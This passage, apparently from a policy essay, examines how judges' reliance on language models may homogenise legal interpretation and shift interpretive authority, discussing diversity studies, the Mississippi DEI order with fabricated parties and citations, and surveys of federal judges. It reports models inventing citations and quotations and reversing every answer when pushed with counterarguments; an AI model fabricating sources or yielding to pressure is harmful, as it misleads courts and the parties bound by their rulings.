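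Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this to the trampoline in *Snell*. They argue that asking a chatbot whether installing it was "landscaping" assumes that the question has one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics dispute the model's ability, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute that a single answer exists, because "landscaping" could mean changing land for looks, maintaining natural features or altering the environment in general. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings, weigh policy and defend the choice in public, where others can criticise or appeal it.

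That argument is sound, but *Snell* is a poor example of it. The paper describes the model's reply as an unqualified conclusion, but ChatGPT's reply was only that the work "can be considered" part of landscaping, and Bard's gave two readings. Newsom also compared definitions and published his reasoning. The Iowa school district's use of ChatGPT to screen library books is a better example, because each book had to get a yes or a no. The Bible has passages that allude to sex acts, and a librarian couldn't learn from either answer why it is a borderline case.

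### How an unstable model can still narrow the range

In the experiments described earlier, rewording a question can change a model's answer, and Grimmelmann and colleagues call the results "brittle and arbitrary". With this much variation, the worry that everyone will get the same answer may seem misplaced.

But most of the instability tests deliberately reworded yes-or-no questions. Open questions have many possible answers, and a model can switch between the two most common ones without producing the rest.

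A measure from ecology makes this easier to see. Hill–Shannon diversity is *D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of answers that give reading *i*. The result is an effective number of readings. Four equally common readings score 4, and the score falls towards 1 as one reading takes over. Here are invented figures for a phrase with four legitimate readings:

| Reading | People | Model, wording A | Model, wording B |
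|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| Third | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

This model is extremely unstable, since changing the prompt's wording nearly reverses its answer. Yet if half of its users choose each wording, they get an effective 2.0 readings, compared with 3.6 from people. If nine in ten users choose wording A, the effective number falls to 1.5. Judges probably use similar prompts, because anyone looking for ordinary meaning is likely to ask "What is the ordinary meaning of …?", as Newsom did.

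Models can also widen the range of readings. When nearly everyone agrees on what a text means, an unstable model adds other readings, most of them useless. Different companies' models can also disagree with each other, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research showing that models apply different implicit definitions of "hate speech". Whether a shared tool narrows the range of readings therefore has to be measured for each kind of question.

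### Essays on public questions

The most direct comparison of people and models comes from opinion essays. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 195 *New York Times* debates, in which several invited writers had answered the same question, and 61 longer *Boston Review* forums, then had GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax models answer the same questions. Their title, *Argument Collapse*, refers to the tendency of different companies' models to return to the same few arguments.

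Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in an equal-sized sample from the same debate and group overlapped with it. In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In *Boston Review* the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene while giving up the pursuit of total sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did. Other human writers wrote about advertising, cultural differences or religious purification.

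The results on supporting reasons may matter more for courts, because judges who agree on an outcome often disagree about why. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited specific cases or concrete measures, while the models relied on general principles and hedged claims.

The reported gap probably overstates how much variety a court would lose. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays to one representative main argument, so the 3.4% leaves out variation within a model. Editors who commission a debate presumably look for writers who disagree, but nobody assigns judges to a case for that reason. The researchers also measured variety, not quality, and warn that their findings may not apply to legal reasoning.

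Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap. For six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. Some of these forums were too recent for the models to have seen in training.

Training may explain part of this homogenization. Kim and colleagues ran six automated evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, and all six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones. A developer who tunes a model with evaluators like these would reward it for making common arguments.

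Axios (2026) reports that researchers found AI also pushes users toward a more standard style, with less varied vocabulary and sentence structure.

### Contested terms

Some of the phrases that courts interpret, such as "free speech", are also topics people ask chatbots about. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including free speech and democracy, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity of each topic.

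Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as showing that models offer only a small set of generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech". The revised results are more mixed. The most common claims were broad and general, but diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic. That is not a small set, though it is fewer than the 3,110 from the top 40 Google results for each topic.

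Bringing out that variety took 200 prompts per topic, though, and someone who asks once sees very little of it. The measure also counts all claims equally, even false ones, so a date in the history of democracy adds as much to the score as a rival account of what democracy is.

Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, which is a problem for courts because they would probably want the most capable model available. Giving models web search results raised the diversity of their claims by about 70% on average. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if model-written text came to dominate the sources. The same problem would arise in legal databases if they filled up with model-drafted judgments.

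An answer can be correct and still leave out most of the alternatives. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) describes asking leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know about 200 proofs, but across ten samples the models gave only Euclid's. The paper distinguishes the variety a model shows by default from the variety a user can recover by asking for alternatives, and reports that even strong prompting recovered only some of what was missing. But it compares models with reference lists rather than with people, and many mathematicians would probably also start with Euclid's proof.

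### Judgments and legal memos

No study seems to have measured whether court rulings have become more alike since judges began using language models. The closest causal evidence on real judgments concerns Wikipedia.

In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) had law faculty and students write articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. They matched the cases by area of law, year and citation history to make the groups comparable, then put a randomly chosen 77 articles on Wikipedia and held back the other 77. Publishing an article raised a decision's citations by more than 20%, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia articles are heavily influencing judges’ decisions, study finds*, and later judgments echoed the articles' language.

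The effect appeared in the High Court but not in the two courts above it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the High Court's heavier caseload makes a quick summary more tempting. They also found signs that the influence came through lawyers as well as judges and their staff.

The trial shows that a convenient shared text can change which precedents judges cite and how they write about them, but not that variety fell. A new article might have drawn judges' attention to a decision they would otherwise have overlooked, making their citations more varied.

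Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a Canadian column about judges who write with AI, describes a study that used ChatGPT to generate more than 140,000 legal memos. ChatGPT systematically recommended prosecution, even when the prompt took the defence's side, described minimal evidence or included clear constitutional violations. The finding is about the direction of one model's advice, not how much that advice varied, but such a bias would push every office that used the tool the same way.

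### How to measure convergence in rulings

Steph Swierenga, a reader commenting on the Slaw column, proposed tracking how varied judges' citations are and how similar the texts of their judgments are, and comparing both with the years before AI drafting. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so rulings from before 2023 would make a reasonable baseline.

Hill–Shannon diversity could measure how widely judges spread their citations. If judges in a certain kind of case cite 50 precedents equally often, the score is 50. If half of the citations go to one precedent and the other 49 share the rest evenly, the score falls to 14, even though judges still cite all 50. The samples from each year need to be comparable, because a larger sample includes more of the rarely cited cases.

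To measure textual similarity, researchers could turn each judgment into a vector and calculate the average cosine similarity between judgments that different judges wrote in comparable cases. They should first remove quotations from statutes and earlier rulings, since judges are supposed to share those.

A rise in similarity wouldn't be enough to show that judges' use of AI caused it. A new leading precedent also concentrates citations, and lawyers who use chatbots may bring the same arguments to judges who don't. Researchers could measure the change in similarity in courts that adopted an AI tool and subtract the change in courts that didn't. MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* describes the same kind of comparison in the Irish trial. A court service could get better evidence by introducing the tool to courts in a random order. Unreported use of chatbots in the comparison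 courts would tend to make the measured effect too small.

Neither measure captures readings directly, since two judgments can cite the same cases in similar language and reach opposite results. Researchers could compare readings by giving judges the same hypothetical case, letting a random half consult a model, and measuring how much answers and reasons vary within each group.

### The cost of a shared error

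Suppose nine judges vote on a question with one correct answer and one wrong one. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five judges are, which has this probability:

P = Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of judges can be right more often than any one of them because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If nine judges all copy a model that is right 70% of the time, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

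Partial copying does nearly as much harm. Suppose four judges copy the model and five decide independently. When the model is right, the majority is wrong only if all five independent judges are wrong, which is very rare. When the model is wrong, all five must be right to outvote the copiers, which happens only 17% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so four copiers remove most of the benefit of having nine judges.

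The assumptions are strong. Some legal questions have no correct answer, and real judges discuss a case before they vote. They also read the same briefs and had similar training, so their errors are correlated even without a model, and their majority is probably right less than 90% of the time. The model might also be right much more than 70% of the time. Above about 90%, nine judges who copied it would be right more often than the majority of nine independent judges. GPT-4's 83% agreement with lay majorities on insurance coverage would fall short of that, even if the lay majority's reading always counted as correct.

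If the nine judges instead sit in nine separate courts, each court is right 70% of the time whether or not it copies the model. But nine courts that copy the model will all make the same mistake on three questions in ten, compared with about one in 50,000 if they decide independently. A shared mistake also creates no split between appeals courts, so the U.S. Supreme Court is less likely to review it.

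Using several companies' models helps only if they make different mistakes. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) identifies prosecutors' accounts of the facts as the source of models' tendency to predict guilty verdicts, and different companies' models could easily pick up the same tendency from similar material. The researchers added an AI agent that argues for the defence, which reduced false predictions of guilt on a set of innocent defendants. Specially trained models had failed on that set.

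### Why some sameness is good

Under a clear rule, two people who ride identical scooters into the same park should get the same result, whichever judge they draw. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 applied Wyoming's rule more reliably than the judges did. A tool that helped judges apply the rule as reliably as GPT-5 would make their rulings more alike and the law fairer. Kirsten and colleagues likewise accept that people often need a standard answer.

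Courts also had shared sources long before chatbots. Judges consult the same few dictionaries, and the Irish High Court seems to have relied on Wikipedia. The News' *Lawyering is thinking* reports that Patti Ogden warned in 1993 that the new online legal databases were giving researchers false confidence. A lawyer who trusted the search results might never find a case missing from them.

The Slaw column concedes that judgments need some conformity, and cites a dissertation by the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan arguing that written reasons should be more standardised. But it objects that judges should choose their shared habits for legal reasons instead of inheriting them from a developer's training choices. That is fair, although judges didn't choose how their databases rank search results either.

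Uniform readings seem most valuable where the law is settled and differences between judges are mostly mistakes. They are riskier where a term's meaning is still unsettled, because when courts try different readings, later courts can see how each works in practice before choosing among them. Judges are also more likely to want a chatbot's help with unsettled terms than with settled ones.

### Keeping several readings in view

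Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose training models to detect when a question has several reasonable readings, and rewarding them for listing the readings or asking what the user means. They also suggest that interfaces show the readings side by side, with a short reason for each, and that models point out choices a prompt leaves open instead of silently filling them in.

Institutions could also change how they use the tools. In one content moderation system the paper describes, the model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to people. This method makes good use of instability, but it won't catch a reading that is wrong under every paraphrase. The paper also suggests asking whether a new case is more like an allowed example or a prohibited one, much as a common-law judge compares precedents.

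Asking for more readings helps, within limits. When Kim and colleagues told models to make their essays as varied as possible, each model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Pooling the essays from all five models raised the figure to 73.9%. The pooled essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

A chatbot's list of possible readings is likely to include the ones most lawyers would think of and miss some unusual ones. A judge who assumes the list is complete may stop looking too early, so it would be safer for judges to write their own list of readings before asking the chatbot for more.

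## How interpretive authority can move from the judge to the model

Drift of authority is a gradual shift in who settles what a text means in practice, while the formal office stays the same. Listing the possible readings of a clause is part of interpreting it, so a judge who opens a chatbot before listing them herself may end up doing a little less of the interpreting each year, although nobody decided that she should.

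Posner and Saran begin *Judge AI* with Chief Justice John Roberts's 2023 prediction that "human judges will be around for a while". He is probably right, but much of judges' interpretive authority could still drift to models, because that doesn't require replacing any judges.

### Drift, delegation, assistance and automation bias

Open delegation happens when the people entitled to make a decision announce that a model will make it instead. If a legislature let a model rule on parking fines, voters could object and a motorist could challenge the statute. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) summarises, cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. A judge could follow that advice sincerely and still lose authority to a model through drift, which can happen without any act of delegation.

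A model assists a judge when it makes the work faster or better but the judge still decides what the text means. For example, a search tool that finds a forgotten precedent is assisting if the judge then reads the precedent and decides how much weight to give it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In a 1999 study using a simulated flight task, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues distinguished errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine didn't alert them, from errors of commission, where they follow the machine despite good evidence that it is wrong. A judge makes an error of omission if she overlooks a reading that the model left out, and an error of commission if she adopts a reading that the statute in front of her contradicts.

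Drift is a pattern across an institution, and it can happen even when no individual judge shows the fault in judgment called automation bias. A judge who has closely checked fifty drafts and found them sound can sensibly check the next fifty less closely. But after a few years of this, the model's drafts determine the answers to most of the questions that nobody thought to check.

A simple test is to ask what would have happened if the model had given the opposite answer. Suppose a clause has two readings, A and B, and define

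*s* = P(court adopts A | model favours A) − P(court adopts A | model favours B)

If *s* is 0, the model's preference makes no difference to the ruling, and if *s* is 1, the model decides. Drift is a rise in *s* over time in a court whose formal powers haven't changed.

A judge who follows good arguments will often follow a well-argued draft, so a high *s* isn't always a bad sign. In Schauer's terms, *s* doesn't distinguish a judge who finds the model's reasons convincing from one who accepts the answer because of where it came from. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting a bad argument in the draft, because the judge who weighs reasons should then stop following it.

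### From framing the issue to citing the ruling

In American courts, the parties normally frame the dispute. In their briefs, they argue over which question matters and which cases bear on it, and each side attacks the other's account. Software can now do some of this before the judge has read either brief. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes Westlaw Advantage, a version of Thomson Reuters' legal research service that can write a memo with arguments on both sides within minutes. According to its marketing, lawyers can also see the analysis of both parties' briefs that is available to judges, including "the most relevant authority that neither party cited".

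Thomson Reuters' tool could improve rulings by finding important cases that the lawyers missed. But people at the company have to decide what makes an authority relevant, and their choice affects what the judge thinks the case is about. Lawyers who can see the same analysis also have a reason to write briefs that do well on it. The tool's designers gain some of the parties' influence over how the case is framed.

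The people who design a model's interface can influence how a judge interprets a text, as can the people who design the model. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design is a "critical variable" in how judges use models, drawing on Judge Newsom's opinions in *Snell* and *Deleon*. A chat window that returns one paragraph makes it easy for a judge to treat the question as answered, whereas the side-by-side display that Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest would leave the choice open.

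Next, the model writes a first draft, which usually includes a result. Whoever writes the prompt gains influence here, and in many chambers that will be a law clerk rather than the judge. The developer also gains influence, through the model's tendencies. If GPT-4o leans towards affirming lower courts, as Posner and Saran suspect, a court that drafts with it would start most appeals with a draft that affirms. The developer doesn't choose who wins any particular case, but it influences the average outcome across thousands of cases, which no single judge or clerk has been able to do.

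The judge then edits the draft, which is a good way to catch errors on the page but a poor way to notice omissions. If the draft treats "landscaping" as obviously covering trampolines, nothing in it will remind her of the narrower reading. Even errors on the page can be hard to see. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports on *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, in which the Sixth Circuit reprimanded a lawyer whose AI tool had cited real cases but invented quotations from them. Checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed the invented quotations.

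A judge who starts from a model's draft may fit reasons to it. Judges sometimes vote one way, try to write the opinion, find that the reasoning doesn't hold up, and change their vote. That check depends on writing being hard, but a model can write a fluent opinion for either side, so a bad result may no longer be hard to defend. Both models that Coan and Surden tested reversed every answer when given counterarguments.

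Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that opinions will become easier to produce and often less deliberative. He also expects courts to use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy, and the public to become more cynical to avoid being fooled. Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, say it's unclear how well law schools can keep their promise to teach students to "think" like lawyers if the students no longer do their own writing.

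Human judges also fit reasons to results. The war crimes experiment suggests this, since sympathy affected the judges' decisions but they didn't mention it in their reasons. So less is lost at this step than if written opinions had always been honest records of how judges decided, though a judge who rationalises her own hunch still decides the case herself.

Finally, other courts cite the ruling. If it comes from a higher court, a model's guess about a word now binds lower-court judges who have never used a model. Later models may also learn from the ruling, or retrieve it when somebody asks about the same word. At least one judge has already addressed AI agents directly in an opinion, as Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (December 2026) reported.

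| Step | Who gains influence | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the issue | Designers of research tools | The parties' lawyers |
| First draft | The model's developer, and whoever writes the prompt | The judge, and clerks who used to draft |
| Editing | Whoever chose what the draft leaves out | The judge |
| Fitting reasons | Whoever settled the result before the reasons existed | The losing party, who must appeal against reasons that didn't produce the result |
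| Citation | The court that ruled earliest, and its tools | Later courts and parties |

A court need not go through every step. A judge can accept the model's framing of the question and write every word herself, or reject its framing and use the model only to edit her prose. The early steps probably matter more than the late ones, because a judge who takes her question from a model will answer that question however carefully she writes.

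### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

The most fully documented example of a model's draft becoming a court order comes from Mississippi. In 2025 a state law, House Bill 1193, restricted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued that June. On 20 July, federal judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order.

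*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes what the appeals court later found in Wingate's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programming because of the law. It also cited declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

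The order also misquoted the law. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists four phrases that the order attributed to House Bill 1193 but that aren't in the act. Two are "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". Donald Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training defined the other two, "race or sex scapegoating" and "race or sex stereotyping", and some states later copied them into their laws. The draft may therefore have described a typical law of this kind instead of Mississippi's. If so, the mistake is worse than a fake citation, because the court was interpreting words that the legislature never enacted.

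The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. Without explanation, the court replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. Six days later the state asked the court to post both versions for "accuracy and completeness of the court docket", as ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports. Judge Wingate refused on 1 August. He attributed the problems to "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He also entered a longer-lasting preliminary injunction against the law.

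Wingate gave an explanation only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October 2025 to ask what part AI had played. Wingate answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". He wrote that the draft had reached the docket without his chambers' standard review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight".

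The corrected order was still wrong because it cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, although the news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate's account explains how the first version got out, but the court issued the replacement after the state had warned it in writing, and somebody should have checked every citation in the new order.

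Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a Fifth Circuit judge asked on appeal whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That is nearly the same as asking how large *s* was in Wingate's chambers, and nobody could really answer it. Wingate might have blocked the law whatever the draft contained. In that case, the errors would be embarrassing, but he would still have made the decision himself.

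On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction, so Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. The panel cited the fabrications and what it regarded as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read it. It imposed no sanction. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case.

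In his opinion, Judge Jerry Smith accuses the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. If Wingate was pursuing an agenda, he kept his authority and misused it. But if the reasoning came from Perplexity's draft and nobody in chambers examined it, he had lost some of that authority without noticing.

The case is good evidence that a model's text can pass through a federal judge's chambers with very little checking. It is weaker evidence of drift, because it is a single accident. The error was also unusually easy to catch, since a party can readily tell when an opinion names plaintiffs who never sued it. If the draft had named the right parties, quoted the right statute and chosen the narrower of two defensible readings because the model did, the state would have had no such error to raise in a motion. The Volokh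 Conspiracy recommends that litigants check any adverse decision for hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources. This is easy and sensible advice, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had chosen the reading.

On the day Wingate withdrew his order, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated case outcomes and contained fake quotations.

### What federal judges report

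The best figures on how often judges use AI come from a Northwestern University survey of US federal judges in December 2025. The researchers, with the New York City Bar Association, drew a random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738, and only 112 answered. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* lists the 502 as 182 district, 177 magistrate, 92 bankruptcy and 51 appeals court judges.

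Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. LawNext, a legal technology site, reports what they used them for:

| Task | Judges who reported it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| "Inform decisions" | 4.5% |
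| Editing filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting filed documents, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| "Make decisions" | 1.8% |

In this survey, few judges let a model write their rulings. Many more use one for research, where its output can frame the issue. The survey didn't measure how much that research changed anyone's view of a case.

The survey's small percentages represent very few people; 1.8% is about two judges. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the overall results, but for a share as small as two in 110, an exact calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 6.4%. Among all 1,738 judges, that would be between a few and about 110 people.

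The range is also valid only if the judges who answered resemble the more than three-quarters who didn't. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Two months after Wingate's letter, those who had used it for orders had good reason not to admit it. One respondent wrote that publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations would mean giving "serious consideration to resigning". Only six appeals court judges took part, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts whose readings bind the most people.

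The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked about particular tools, 38.4% of judges said they had never used one for work, but when asked about tasks, 50.9% said they did not use AI. Some occasional users presumably didn't think of themselves as users.

Judges may not know whether their staff use AI. Thirty percent reported using it for legal research themselves, and 39.8% reported that others in their chambers did. Several were unsure, and one wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI". Another judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, a third permitted or encouraged it, and a quarter had no official policy.

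The survey is also a year old, and both the models and judges' habits have probably changed a lot since.

### Looking for model-written text in rulings

Judges may not know or admit how they use AI, so researchers can look for traces of it in the documents themselves. They usually run an AI-text detector, a program that classifies text as human-written or model-written, first on documents from before ChatGPT and then on recent ones. If it classifies one of the older documents as model-written, that must be a mistake.

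The clearest results for court papers concern complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy ran a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The flagged share rose to 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

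Lawyers and litigants write complaints, so these figures aren't evidence about judges. But they give a rough error rate for legal prose, which matters a lot if model-written opinions are rare. Suppose researchers scan 1,000 opinions with a detector that catches 90% of model-written ones (an invented figure) and wrongly flags one human opinion in 800. If 2% of the opinions are model-written, the detector catches 18 of the 20 and raises about one false alarm, so around 94% of its flags are correct. If only 0.2% are model-written, it catches about two and still raises about one false alarm, so about 59% of its flags are correct.

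The estimate of one mistake in 800 is also uncertain. The true rate could be as high as 0.7%, which would mean about seven false alarms among the 1,000 opinions. Opinions may also be harder to classify than complaints, since judges quote at length and reuse standard phrases. Any study of them should start by measuring false alarms on old opinions from the same courts.

Studies have also found rising AI use in other official texts. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used the detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. The share of text flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to an average of 5% in American documents and 7% in Chinese ones by 2026, with wide margins of error. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant rise. The American signal was strongest in army journal essays and research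 agency news, and absent from the documents closest to AI policymaking. Similarly, the judges' survey found more AI drafting of letters and articles than of orders. Pangram partly funded the study, which is a reason to want replications with other detectors.

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) used a purpose-built classifier on documents from the UK and Sweden. The classifier had a low false positive rate on older texts and detected a strong increase in LLM-generated content after 2021, mostly in the last year or two. The writers consistently failed to disclose their AI use, despite strong recommendations to do so.

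Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor measure of drift in interpretive authority, because it measures who chose the words. It would flag a judge who reached her own conclusion and had a model polish the prose, but miss one who took the model's reading and wrote it up by hand. Atkinson and O'Bryan list distinguishing drafting from editing among the improvements detectors still need. Studies of published opinions also miss most of what courts do because, as Posner and Saran note, the great majority of cases settle or end without an opinion.

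### Whether a draft pulls the judge towards it

Who writes a draft matters more if judges don't fully correct it back to the reading they would have reached alone, and older experiments suggest they wouldn't. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss, which claimed that the case was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for federal court, although the injuries made this plainly wrong. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000, so an irrelevant number lowered the awards by about 29%.

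This is called anchoring, and a model's first draft looks like a strong anchor. It contains a result and an argument for it, and it comes from a source with no obvious stake in the outcome, whereas the judges knew that the motion came from a defendant. But the effect may be weaker on questions of law, where a judge can check the draft against the statute, than on damages for pain, which have no natural scale and so leave people unusually suggestible.

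Judges do not always follow software. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) evaluated a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on pretrial release saw an algorithm's risk scores in only some cases. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions. However, a risk score comes without an argument and can be ignored without extra work, whereas a judge who ignores a finished draft has to write the opinion from scratch.

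The war crimes experiment would be easy to adapt into a direct test. Every judge would get the same briefs and precedents, along with a model's draft. A random half of the judges would get a draft that upholds the conviction, and the other half would get one that reverses it. The difference between the two groups' rates of upholding is *s*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 97 judges in each group. That is about 194 in total, over six times the 31 who took part in the original experiment. Planting a false quotation in some of the drafts would also show how many judges check the quotations.

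Judges have long worked from other people's drafts, so another group should get the same drafts with a clerk's name on them. Without that group, the experiment would show that drafts influence judges, but not that model-written drafts influence them more than clerks' drafts do.

### The comparison with law clerks

The main objection to worrying about this shift in authority is that judges already work from drafts that other people write. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* makes this objection in reply to a retired appellate justice who tried an AI tool and was alarmed to find that it wrote competent legal prose. Clerks and staff attorneys draft memos and tentative rulings every day, and judges review, revise and sign them. The column argues that in more than a century nobody has called this an abdication.

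The history was more contentious than the column suggests. In 1957 William Rehnquist, a former Supreme Court clerk who later became Chief Justice, complained in a magazine article that clerks' political views slanted the material that reached the Justices. But the column is right that the clerk system survived, and that a judge who signs a draft after careful review has made the decision.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, defends the use of AI on similar grounds. In a passage reproduced in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026), he argues that everybody knows important people constantly use staff to write for them, so it is inconsistent to shame ordinary people for using AI. If we do shame them, he writes, "let's shame the relatively powerful for using staff". His post of 4 December 2026, *Against AI-Shaming v2*, is about the rise of AI-written judicial opinions.

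His general argument is convincing that getting help with writing is nothing to be ashamed of, whether the writer is a person with a letter to a landlord or a judge with a heavy caseload and a first draft to write. But shame concerns who deserves credit for the writing, which hardly matters in a ruling. The losing party has to obey the ruling and is entitled to have the person with legal authority decide what the law means. Judges who sign clerks' drafts unread fail that party too, so treating clerks and models consistently could equally mean being stricter about clerks.

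Models also differ from clerks in ways that affect *s*. A judge picks her clerks, learns over some months what each is bad at, and can ask one why a paragraph is there. The clerk can describe what she read and what she was unsure about. A model will also produce an explanation on request, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the draft came about. A clerk who invented ten cases out of eleven would lose her job and perhaps her career, which is partly why judges feel able to trust clerks' citations without checking each one. A model faces no such penalty, so judges who trust its citations in the same way do so without that safeguard.

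Scale is a bigger difference between clerks and models. A clerk with an odd reading of the Fourteenth Amendment affects one judge's cases for a year or two, and a clerk in another chambers may read it the opposite way. When a model produces an odd reading, it affects every chambers that uses the model, so the errors don't cancel out. Many clerks come from the same few law schools, but their readings still differ.

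Some of the differences between a model and a law clerk favour the model. A model doesn't tire late in the day, and its developer can test it on thousands of cases before anybody relies on it, which no judge can do with a clerk. Many state trial judges have little or no help from clerks. Without a model's draft, they may give only two sentences of reasons for a ruling, or issue it six months late.

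The comparison also overlooks courts that use both clerks and models, as one did in Mississippi. Wingate relied on a clerk who relied on Perplexity, and each step gave the next person a false sense of security. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that district judges who leave much of their work to clerks probably won't check for hallucinations. That seems likely. If so, interpretive authority is most likely to drift to models through the long tradition of clerks' drafting, because judges who would never use ChatGPT themselves may already be editing text it wrote for their clerks.

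### Tools built for courts

A court can choose who builds and controls the tool, even though it can't choose a model as a judge chooses a clerk. Judges in the Northwestern survey preferred specialised legal products to general chatbots, at least for frequent use. More judges reported using Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%) than any other product, though ChatGPT came second at 28.6%.

Some companies now build AI tools specifically for courts. The best-known is Learned Hand, a legal AI platform named after the American judge. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, said at the discussion Broadband Breakfast covered that eight in ten state court hearings are delayed. He has an interest in courts seeing the problem that way, but delay is a real harm, and a tool that checks its citations against a database would have caught *Cousins*.

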